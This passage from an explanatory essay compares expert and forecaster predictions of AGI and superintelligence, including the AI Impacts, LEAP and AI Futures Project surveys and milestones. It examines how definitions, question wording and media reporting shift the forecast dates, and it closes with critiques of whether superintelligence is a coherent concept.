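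The version about effects asked how likely it was that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. The version about performance asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions, and the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

These answers are compatible because the questions have different time limits and thresholds. Someone who gave the feedback argument an even chance of being right might still expect the acceleration to take more than two years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not, on the whole, expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. The median answers to these questions have barely changed since 2016, while the forecast date for HLMI has moved 14 years earlier.

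Müller and Bostrom asked a question similar to the performance question, and the median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30. These probabilities were equal to or higher than those in 2023. They should have been lower, because Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was much weaker and AI would have had further to go in the same time. The difference in respondents may explain this, particularly the large number of AGI conference attendees in the earlier survey. People may also have answered from a general impression of what happens after "human-level" AI and paid little attention to the exact definition.

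All these answers date from October 2023. Grace wrote in an October 2025 post, *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, that she had run a fourth round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". They had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026.

### A more recent forecast of AGI

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. Its experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to the project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

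Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a detailed definition. The AI system must be commercially available and must meet two criteria:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
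- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. A system that could do almost everything a lawyer does, but could not question a witness and cost three times a lawyer's salary, might still meet the standard for law. The definition is stricter in that it requires a product customers can buy and specifies the 90th percentile, whereas AI Impacts referred only to "human workers".

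A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and does not mention cost. A system better than 95% of accountants but worse than the best one could meet the definition in the main text but not the one in the footnote.

The institute asked LEAP's panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when the panel would agree, assuming that it would. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

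The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that most panelists will not agree by 2100. Combining the experts' median views gives a 20% chance of agreement by 2039 (80% of 25%), a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Panelists might also agree after AGI arrives, if they needed time to test a new system, or before it arrives, if they judged a system too generously.

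Even the 2050 date is later than the 2047 date that AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI. The LEAP experts were considering a threshold that was easier in most respects, and they had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. Both differences should have made their forecast earlier. The definition therefore cannot explain the later date, which must be due to the form of the question, the choice of experts, or both.

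### The dispute over the 23% figure

The form of a question can mislead even the people who wrote it, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. For rapid progress, the experts' average answer was 23%. The institute's report presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

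The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing the figure as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

Forecasting the panel's verdict is also different from forecasting AI progress. In one of titotal's examples, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert is 90% confident that the panel will recognise it. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The chance of a correct "rapid" verdict is then about 21% and the chance of a mistaken one is about 15%, so the expert should forecast a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid".

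The share of votes is even harder to interpret. Two people might both predict that half the panel will choose "rapid". One thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and that the panel will be unanimous either way, so they predict the average of the two outcomes. The other thinks panelists will choose more or less at random, and could hold any view about AI progress themselves.

Some respondents probably answered the wrong question. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious because it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no lower option to choose.

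The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panelists' votes and check who predicted them accurately. He also said the problem did not greatly affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. The critique accepts the case for questions that can be scored, but recommends also asking people directly how likely they think rapid progress is.

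The 2026 question about AGI avoids part of the problem because the answer is a probability rather than a share of votes. But that probability still depends on the forecaster's beliefs about both AI and the panel.

### Who answers

Different groups also give different answers to identical questions. In the same 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median date for a 50% chance was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. These respondents were also underrepresented because people in their group were less likely to reply, so a representative sample would probably have given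 a slightly earlier date.

The AI Futures Project's survey had a narrower group of respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect HLMI by 2040 and think it might have horrible consequences, a combination common among people who work on AI safety. Their median forecast of 2030 for HLMI reflects the expectations of that community rather than of AI researchers in general.

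The participants' forecasts of AI's progress during 2025 were about right on benchmark scores and too low on companies' revenue. This is some evidence that they understood the field, but it doesn't support their date for HLMI, because the AI Futures Project found that participants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

The LEAP groups' forecasts may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks. In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On 8 May, while that survey was still open, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

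The comparisons differ in how much they can show about the effect of a definition.

| Comparison | Results | What differs | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | 2047 and 2116 | Definition, instruction about disruption, preceding questions | Yes |
| Fixed probabilities and fixed years for HLMI, 2023 | 17 and 34 years | Form of the question | Yes |
| HLMI in the 2022 and 2023 surveys | 2060 and 2047 | Date of the survey, range of venues | No |
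| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public on eight-hour tasks, 2026 | 2030, 2028 and 2037 | Who answers | No, but the question was the same |
| AI Impacts' HLMI, LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's HLMI | 2047, 2050 and 2030 | Definition, form, date and who answers | No |

Only the first two rows are experiments, and only the second isolates a single change. No row isolates the effect of the threshold. The last row compares the headline dates of two surveys, which is the comparison people make most often. The LEAP experts' date is twenty years apart from that of the AI Futures Project's respondents, but neither group's published answers include a date for the other's definition, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the definitions rather than the respondents.

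## What do forecasters ask about instead?

Some forecasters avoid the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" and ask about narrower events. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, now uses "AGI" only as a loose label for several milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, defines each milestone separately and estimates when it will be reached. Others set a threshold for general ability or ask how much AI will change the world.

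### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project divides AI research into two skills. Coding is the work of building and running experiments. "Research taste" is the ability to choose research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Three milestones follow from this division:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's coding in place of its entire coding staff.
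- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also match the research taste of the company's best human researcher, so it can do all of the company's AI research.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) is ahead of the best researcher by twice as much as the best researcher is ahead of the median one.

A SAR only has to equal the best human, despite the word "superhuman" in its name. The definitions also let an AC use at most 5% of the company's computing power for coding, and a SAR at most 1% for research decisions. Without these limits, a system could qualify even if it used so much computing power that the company had little left for experiments.

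All three definitions are based on performance in one field, so a system could qualify as a SAR even if nobody switched it on. But a company that let a SAR run its research would probably have recursive self-improvement even in Anthropic's strict sense, because AI would be designing its own successor.

Later posts describe the milestones as a company's choice between human staff and AIs. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company reaches the AC milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), it reaches the SAR milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

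This test compares AIs alone with people alone, and doesn't measure what they can do together. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI, its AIs could produce 110 without engineers, and the two together produce 1,000. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AIs, so it has reached the AC milestone, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 89%.

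The project's own estimates suggest such a gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expects AI to be making engineers about 20 times as fast when the AC milestone arrives, so engineers could still be very valuable at that point. The December 2025 post describes a SAR as making all human researchers obsolete, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

Companies are unlikely to run the test, but they can ask their staff about smaller sacrifices. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this, and that its median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers correspond to AI making research about 1.3 times as fast.

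Anthropic's staff had estimated a 12-fold speed-up in their own work. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts the researchers would agree. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because OpenAI asked about replacing new AI with older AI, not about having none, so its answers understate the total effect of AI. Even so, asking people what they would give up seems a better check than asking them to guess how many times faster AI makes them.

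### How precise are the resulting dates?

Research milestones are useful because forecasters can connect them to things companies already measure. The AI Futures Project started with METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. It then extended the trend to the horizon that an AC would need.

Nobody knows what that horizon is. In early 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Forecasters also don't know whether time horizons will keep growing exponentially or grow faster than that. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one parameter that controls this could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. The paper's own model doesn't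 use time horizons or separate coding from research taste.

In August 2026 the project added two measures, company revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple method that assumes uplift minus one grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the AC milestone arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes if one of his estimates is different.

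| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months (from Anthropic staff surveys) | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 (average in an April survey of Anthropic staff) | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

The milestone is the same in every row, but the dates span more than two and a half years because people disagree about how useful AI already is. Kokotajlo took the lowest figure from a METR study. METR thought this figure was biased downward because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

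The project's full model also accounts for automation speeding up later progress. It produced similar AC dates from all three measures, which Lifland and colleagues found mildly encouraging. But in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's August post, the authors acknowledge that they might have been unconsciously choosing estimates that confirmed their existing views.

### Matching the best experts at everything

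Research milestones leave out most of what people mean by superintelligence, since a SAR could be incompetent at law, medicine and military strategy. The AI Futures Project's milestone for general ability is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The project uses TED-AI as its definition of "AGI" when it graphs AGI forecasts. TED-AI falls in the gap between Genewein and colleagues' definitions of AGI and ASI. It would not clearly be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it need only match the best experts, while a superintelligence must greatly exceed them.

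The project also defines a TED-AI more concretely. If someone brought a TED-AI into the present and gave it a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It would only need to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI-related computing power.

This version may be easier to meet than the short definition. An AI can replace an accountant by being as good as that accountant, who is probably not among the best in the world. Most jobs that require a top expert could fall within the exempt 5%. The November 2026 post describes TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which is stricter than the version with the 5% exemption.

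### How far ahead must an ASI be?

Bostrom did not say by how much a superintelligence must exceed humans to "greatly exceed" them. The AI Futures Project requires an ASI to be ahead of the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

Suppose the median professional scores 100 on some measure of performance and the best human scores 150. If the gap is a difference, it is 50 points, and an ASI must score 100 points more than the best human, or 250. If the gap is a ratio, the best human scores 1.5 times as much as the median professional. Doubling that gap means multiplying 150 by 1.5 twice, so an ASI must score about 338.

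The project measures the gap in standard deviations, a statistical unit of spread. The method is to find what share of people the AI outperforms, then look up how many standard deviations above the median that share would be on a bell curve. No real population is large enough to rank a system far beyond everyone alive, so the method assumes an unlimited population drawn from parallel Earths. If the best human is 5 standard deviations above the median, an ASI must be at 15.

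The number of points that represents depends on the task. If each standard deviation adds the same number of points, 5 are worth 50 points and 15 are worth 150, so an ASI scores 250. If each one multiplies the score by the same factor, 5 multiply it by 1.5 and 15 multiply it by 1.5 three times, so an ASI scores about 338. Both simple readings can therefore be right, for different kinds of task.

In the project's model, gaps in research taste multiply. In August, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated that the top researcher at an AI company gets about 4 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. On that estimate, a SIAR would get 16 times as much as the top researcher and 64 times as much as the median one.

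The required gap also depends on who counts as a professional. If only exceptional people become theoretical physicists, the median physicist is already close to the best, and the gap is small. The project avoids this by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the profession, and using the median of that group as its "median professional".

The rule is more exact than Bostrom's wording but hard to apply. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^50 would be at least 15 standard deviations above the median. Nobody could find such a person to compare with the machine, so testers would have to assume how ability relates to rank that far above the median.

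Tasks on which biology limits human performance cause a further problem. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than anyone on any parallel Earth, so its rank gives it an infinite lead in standard deviations. It would meet the ASI standard for fast arithmetic whatever margin the rule required. A machine that only just passed the human limit on some other task would also meet the standard for that task.

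### Several levels, or one public test

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold with a scale that compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
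| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms all humans |

"Levels of AGI" rates narrow and general systems separately. It rated AlphaFold as already superhuman in its narrow field and ChatGPT as emerging AGI. It reserves the term ASI for a general system at level 5, the top level. The ratings depend on what a system can do, not on how it works or whether anyone has deployed it, so Summit would reach level 5 without improving itself.

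Level 5 requires a system to outperform everyone, but not by any particular margin. In the earlier example, a score of 151 would meet that standard for the task, while the AI Futures Project would require 250 or 338. A date for "ASI" could therefore be years earlier under the Level 5 definition than under the AI Futures Project's.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a much lower threshold with "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI, in his terms, would also cover the most exceptional human achievements. The AI Futures Project notes that since 2001 Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028. If "human-level" means Minimal AGI, his forecast is about a system far less capable than a TED-AI, which must match the top experts in every field.

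Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has to be able to score its questions afterwards, so each one has rules for what would settle it. One question is whether machines will reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Expert interviewers would put two hours of exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The machine would reach parity if it outscored at least two of the students.

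Such rules leave much less room for argument than "virtually all cognitive tasks". But a machine could excel at a two-hour science exam and still be unable to run a project for six months. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) acknowledges that this question might resolve before a TED-AI exists. When Kokotajlo answered the question in 2018, he gave a 30% chance of parity by 2040, but he was imagining something like TED-AI. Someone with the same expectations who followed the rules literally should have given a higher probability.

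### Measuring the change instead of the machine

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the usual definition of transformative AI, which compares its effects to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This avoids the question of which human abilities a machine must match, but leaves open how to compare a new transition with two old ones that took generations.

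Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, proposed a growth threshold in 2020. World economic growth became roughly ten times as fast during the industrial revolution, so she thought of transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration. Growth of 2 to 3% a year would become 20 to 30%. At 25%, the world economy would double about every three years, compared with every 28 at 2.5%.

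Cotra added the assumption that people would use the software everywhere it was profitable. Her definition therefore concerns the effect AI could have, which brings it closer to a definition by performance. An AI that governments kept out of the economy might still be transformative in her sense, but it would not have caused the transition Karnofsky described.

Revenue is a simpler economic measure. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project admits that it is unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. At that growth rate, however, lowering the threshold from $100 trillion to $10 trillion would bring the date forward by only about 20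 months. A more serious doubt is whether the growth could continue, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off.

The statistician Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their overall effect on society. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what level AI would reach on the scale by 2040. The table shows the average probabilities.

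| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards (level 7, "technology of the decade") | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of these experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

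The experts' implied chance of transformative AI by 2040 depends on where the reader places the industrial revolution on the scale. It is 35% if the industrial revolution ranks with agriculture and 70% if it ranks with electricity.

### When ability and effect come apart

The same experts' median answers imply about a 20% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI existed. Yet they gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI would have at least as great an effect as agriculture did. Some of the difference may come from comparing medians with averages, or from the panel being slow to agree that AGI had arrived. But the experts may also believe that AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

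That belief is reasonable. Agriculture and electricity transformed society without being intelligent, and thousands of specialised programs, each about as good as a competent clerk, could together change most workplaces. This outcome would count in a forecast based on effects but not in a forecast of TED-AI or ASI.

The opposite can happen too. A TED-AI might do no outside work, like Summit in its locked laboratory, or cost too much to run, or employers might be slow to change how they work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that the effects of AI already in use would take more than a decade to spread through institutions and labour markets even if all progress stopped.

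Shopping assistants show how much adoption can depend on things other than ability. According to Observer, OpenAI's pilot of Instant Checkout with Walmart had disappointing results. Walmart's own chatbot did better inside an app that customers already used, and about half of the app's users have tried it.

AI may also fail to have an expected effect because it lacks the ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI managing much shorter tasks in messy real work. On this view, if strong benchmark scores come with little economic change, the cause could be weak ability at real work rather than slow adoption by employers. Forecasters can apply definitions based on effects without deciding between these explanations, so those definitions don't help identify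 the right one.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts, milestone by milestone

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the project revised its forecasts several times and shifted its emphasis from one milestone to another. The dates below are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), 2032 (Lifland) | – | December 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2035 (Lifland) |
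| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | – | About 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | – |
| November 2026 | – | Likely in 2027 (all authors) | 35–65% before 2028 |

Only dates in the same column are comparable. Kokotajlo's AC date moved forward by about two years between January and August, but comparing his January date for TED-AI with his August date for AC would make the shift look like three years.

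Forecasters with similar medians can also differ greatly in how uncertain they are. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an AC would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's median was only about two years later, but he did not reach 90% until October 2070.

The assumptions changed as well. In August, the AI Futures Project admitted it had been unclear about whether its earlier dates allowed for a government slowdown, and decided that its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as was technically feasible. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it would not be shown wrong if governments or companies paused AI development and no SAR appeared in 2027.

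The November revision rests mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They then estimated the SAR date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty.
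- Extending the automation levels that Anthropic had reported for its research tasks gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February 2027. The date became later when they also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May.

These methods all draw on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic has probably increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which could explain much of the acceleration. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of that computing power alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

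The TED-AI forecast also assumes that general ability soon follows once AI can do AI research. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of a SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. If a SAR has to come first, the forecaster must think there is about a 71% chance that a TED-AI follows by the end of the year if a SAR arrives in 2027.

Mowshowitz accepts the assumption because a company could use a SAR to build better AI quickly. Tadepalli objects that progress in other fields may depend on data from outside AI research, which a SAR could not produce just by being good at research. METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research, so it gives little reason to favour either side on whether AI would stall between a SAR and a TED-AI.

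### What happens when reports merge the milestones

Observer wrote in April 2026 that the project had moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match the two forecasters' winter medians for an Automated Coder. Their medians for AGI, which they define as TED-AI, were December 2030 and January 2035. The article therefore reported the Automated Coder dates as AGI dates, which put the later end of the range about three years too early.

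The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described *AI 2027* as a scenario in which AI develops a "superintelligence" capable of fully autonomous coding. The project treats fully autonomous coding (AC) and superintelligence (ASI) as separate milestones, with SAR and TED-AI between them. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from AC to ASI would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three.

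The project's clarification lists The Independent among several outlets that made two other mistakes. They treated model results based on Lifland's estimates as Kokotajlo's view, and they compared an old "mode" with a new result based on median estimates. The mode is the single most likely year, while the median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened.

A forecaster might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. A reporter who compared last year's mode with this year's median would report a three-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

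After the November update, the confusion was more often about the word "superintelligence". Tadepalli summarised the TED-AI forecast as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, and Mowshowitz used the word for both a SAR and a TED-AI. The project reserves the word for systems well beyond the best humans. Tadepalli also presented a probability of 35 to 65% as a flat prediction.

Even the AI Futures Project's history of its own forecasts combines different events. According to that history, Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from 2050 to 2030 during 2020. The project inferred the 2050 date from his 40% chance of HLMI by 2040. The 2030 date comes from a statement that there was about a 50% chance of passing "the point of no return" by then. People could lose the ability to change the outcome before any TED-AI existed, so some of the 20-year shift may come from the change of question.

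## Is the concept itself sound?

Careful definitions prevent people from mistaking one milestone for another, but some critics think no definition of superintelligence would help, because the idea itself is confused. They question the notion of intelligence, the counting of domains, the picture of a single mind, the link between ability and power, how much room there is for improvement above the human level, and whether superintelligence can be tested for.

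### Is intelligence one quantity?

The word "superintelligence" implies that intelligence comes in amounts, like height, and that a machine could have far more of it than a person. But researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, mentions that Shane Legg once listed 71 definitions, and proposes three levels of intelligence rather than another single definition. Immediate intelligence is choosing the best action here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime. Full-spectrum intelligence adds much else that people have, including language, self-awareness, feelings and the ability to collaborate. Real minds approximate each level to different degrees, so they occupy different places in a space rather than on a single scale.

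Summit is hard to place on a single scale of intelligence. If its memory is as fixed as its design, it cannot learn, so in Rosenbloom's terms it has superb immediate intelligence but no cumulative intelligence. A child learning to talk has some of both. Nobody can say which is more intelligent overall without first deciding how much weight to give learning.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related objection in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, calling it a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a first step along a continuum to general intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), denying that "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies.

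Bostrom's 2014 definition avoids most of these problems because it compares performance domain by domain. Suppose the best human scores 60 at translation, 70 at diagnosis and 50 at chess, each on its own scale. One machine scores 90, 95 and 99, and another scores 99, 80 and 90. Both machines beat the human in every domain, and we can see this without combining scores from different scales. There may be no answer to which machine is more intelligent, since each beats the other at something. Someone who dislikes the word "intelligence" can make the same comparison without using it.

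Eliezer Yudkowsky's grades of performance work in this way. Each applies to one domain at a time.

| Grade | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin |
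| Optimal | Impossible to improve on |

Yudkowsky calls a system a superintelligence if it is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. He includes "optimal" because nobody, however intelligent, can beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe.

Legg and Marcus Hutter took the opposite approach in 2007 and tried to define a single quantity after all. Their measure gives an agent a score in every possible environment that a computer could simulate, and then adds up the scores:

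intelligence of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in the environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more.

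For example, suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit program and a complex one with a 10-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets a total of about 0.113. An agent that scores 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one gets about 0.063, so it ranks lower.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. If another language needed 10 bits for the first environment and 3 for the second, the totals would be about 0.001 and 0.125, and the ranking would reverse. For this reason, Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute the exact score of a real system. The measure also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. It contains no human threshold, so anyone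 using it to identify a superintelligence would first have to work out a person's score.

The objection therefore holds against claims that treat intelligence as a number, such as "ten times as intelligent as a human", which has no clear meaning. It is much weaker against a definition that requires superiority in each domain, though such a definition still needs a list of domains and a way to measure the margin within each.

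### Who decides what counts as a domain?

Bostrom requires superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest, but there is no natural way to count domains. Suppose a system far surpasses humans in 19 of 20 domains and does worse than them only in law. Most people would accept 95% as virtually all. But law could also be counted as five domains: drafting, research, negotiation, advocacy and judging. If the system does worse than humans in all five, it surpasses them in 19 of 24 domains, or 79%, and may no longer count as a superintelligence, even though its abilities have not changed.

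The system's owners could reply by splitting one of the domains it wins. If they divide mathematics into ten branches and keep law as one domain, the system wins 28 of 29 domains, or 97%.

Weights would prevent this. If law counts for 5% of the total, splitting it into five leaves each part with 1%, and the system still wins 95% however finely anyone divides the list. But someone has to choose the weights. If they are based on wages, a domain that employs many highly paid people could count for far more than 5%, and mathematics might count for almost nothing. Bostrom's guide, economic or strategic significance, suggests which domains should have large weights but not how large.

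Another solution is to fix the list in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the AI Futures Project counts remote jobs in the United States. Both lists have arbitrary boundaries, but two people who use the same list will get the same answer.

How the domains are divided matters for borderline systems, and the first candidates for the label will probably be borderline. A system like Summit qualifies under any division. Yudkowsky's "every cognitive domain" removes the need to count domains, but then a single odd weakness disqualifies a system that surpasses humanity at everything else, which Bostrom's mazurka exception is meant to avoid.

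Splitting a domain can also expose a weakness that an average hides. A machine might get better medical results overall than any doctor and still be poor at noticing that a patient is frightened. Whether it surpasses humans at medicine depends on whether noticing fear counts as part of medicine or as a separate domain.

### One mind or many services?

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it is misleading to picture a superintelligence as a single being with plans, as the term suggests. He described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many AI services could together eventually do anything people wanted done. Each service would do a limited task with limited resources and then deliver the result. One might translate documents, another design bridges, and others develop new services. Drexler expected AI to speed up AI research, but the improvement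 would happen across the whole research process and would not require a program that rewrites itself.

Such a collection could meet Bostrom's definition, since his collective form allows for many smaller intellects, but it depends on whether they perform as a system.

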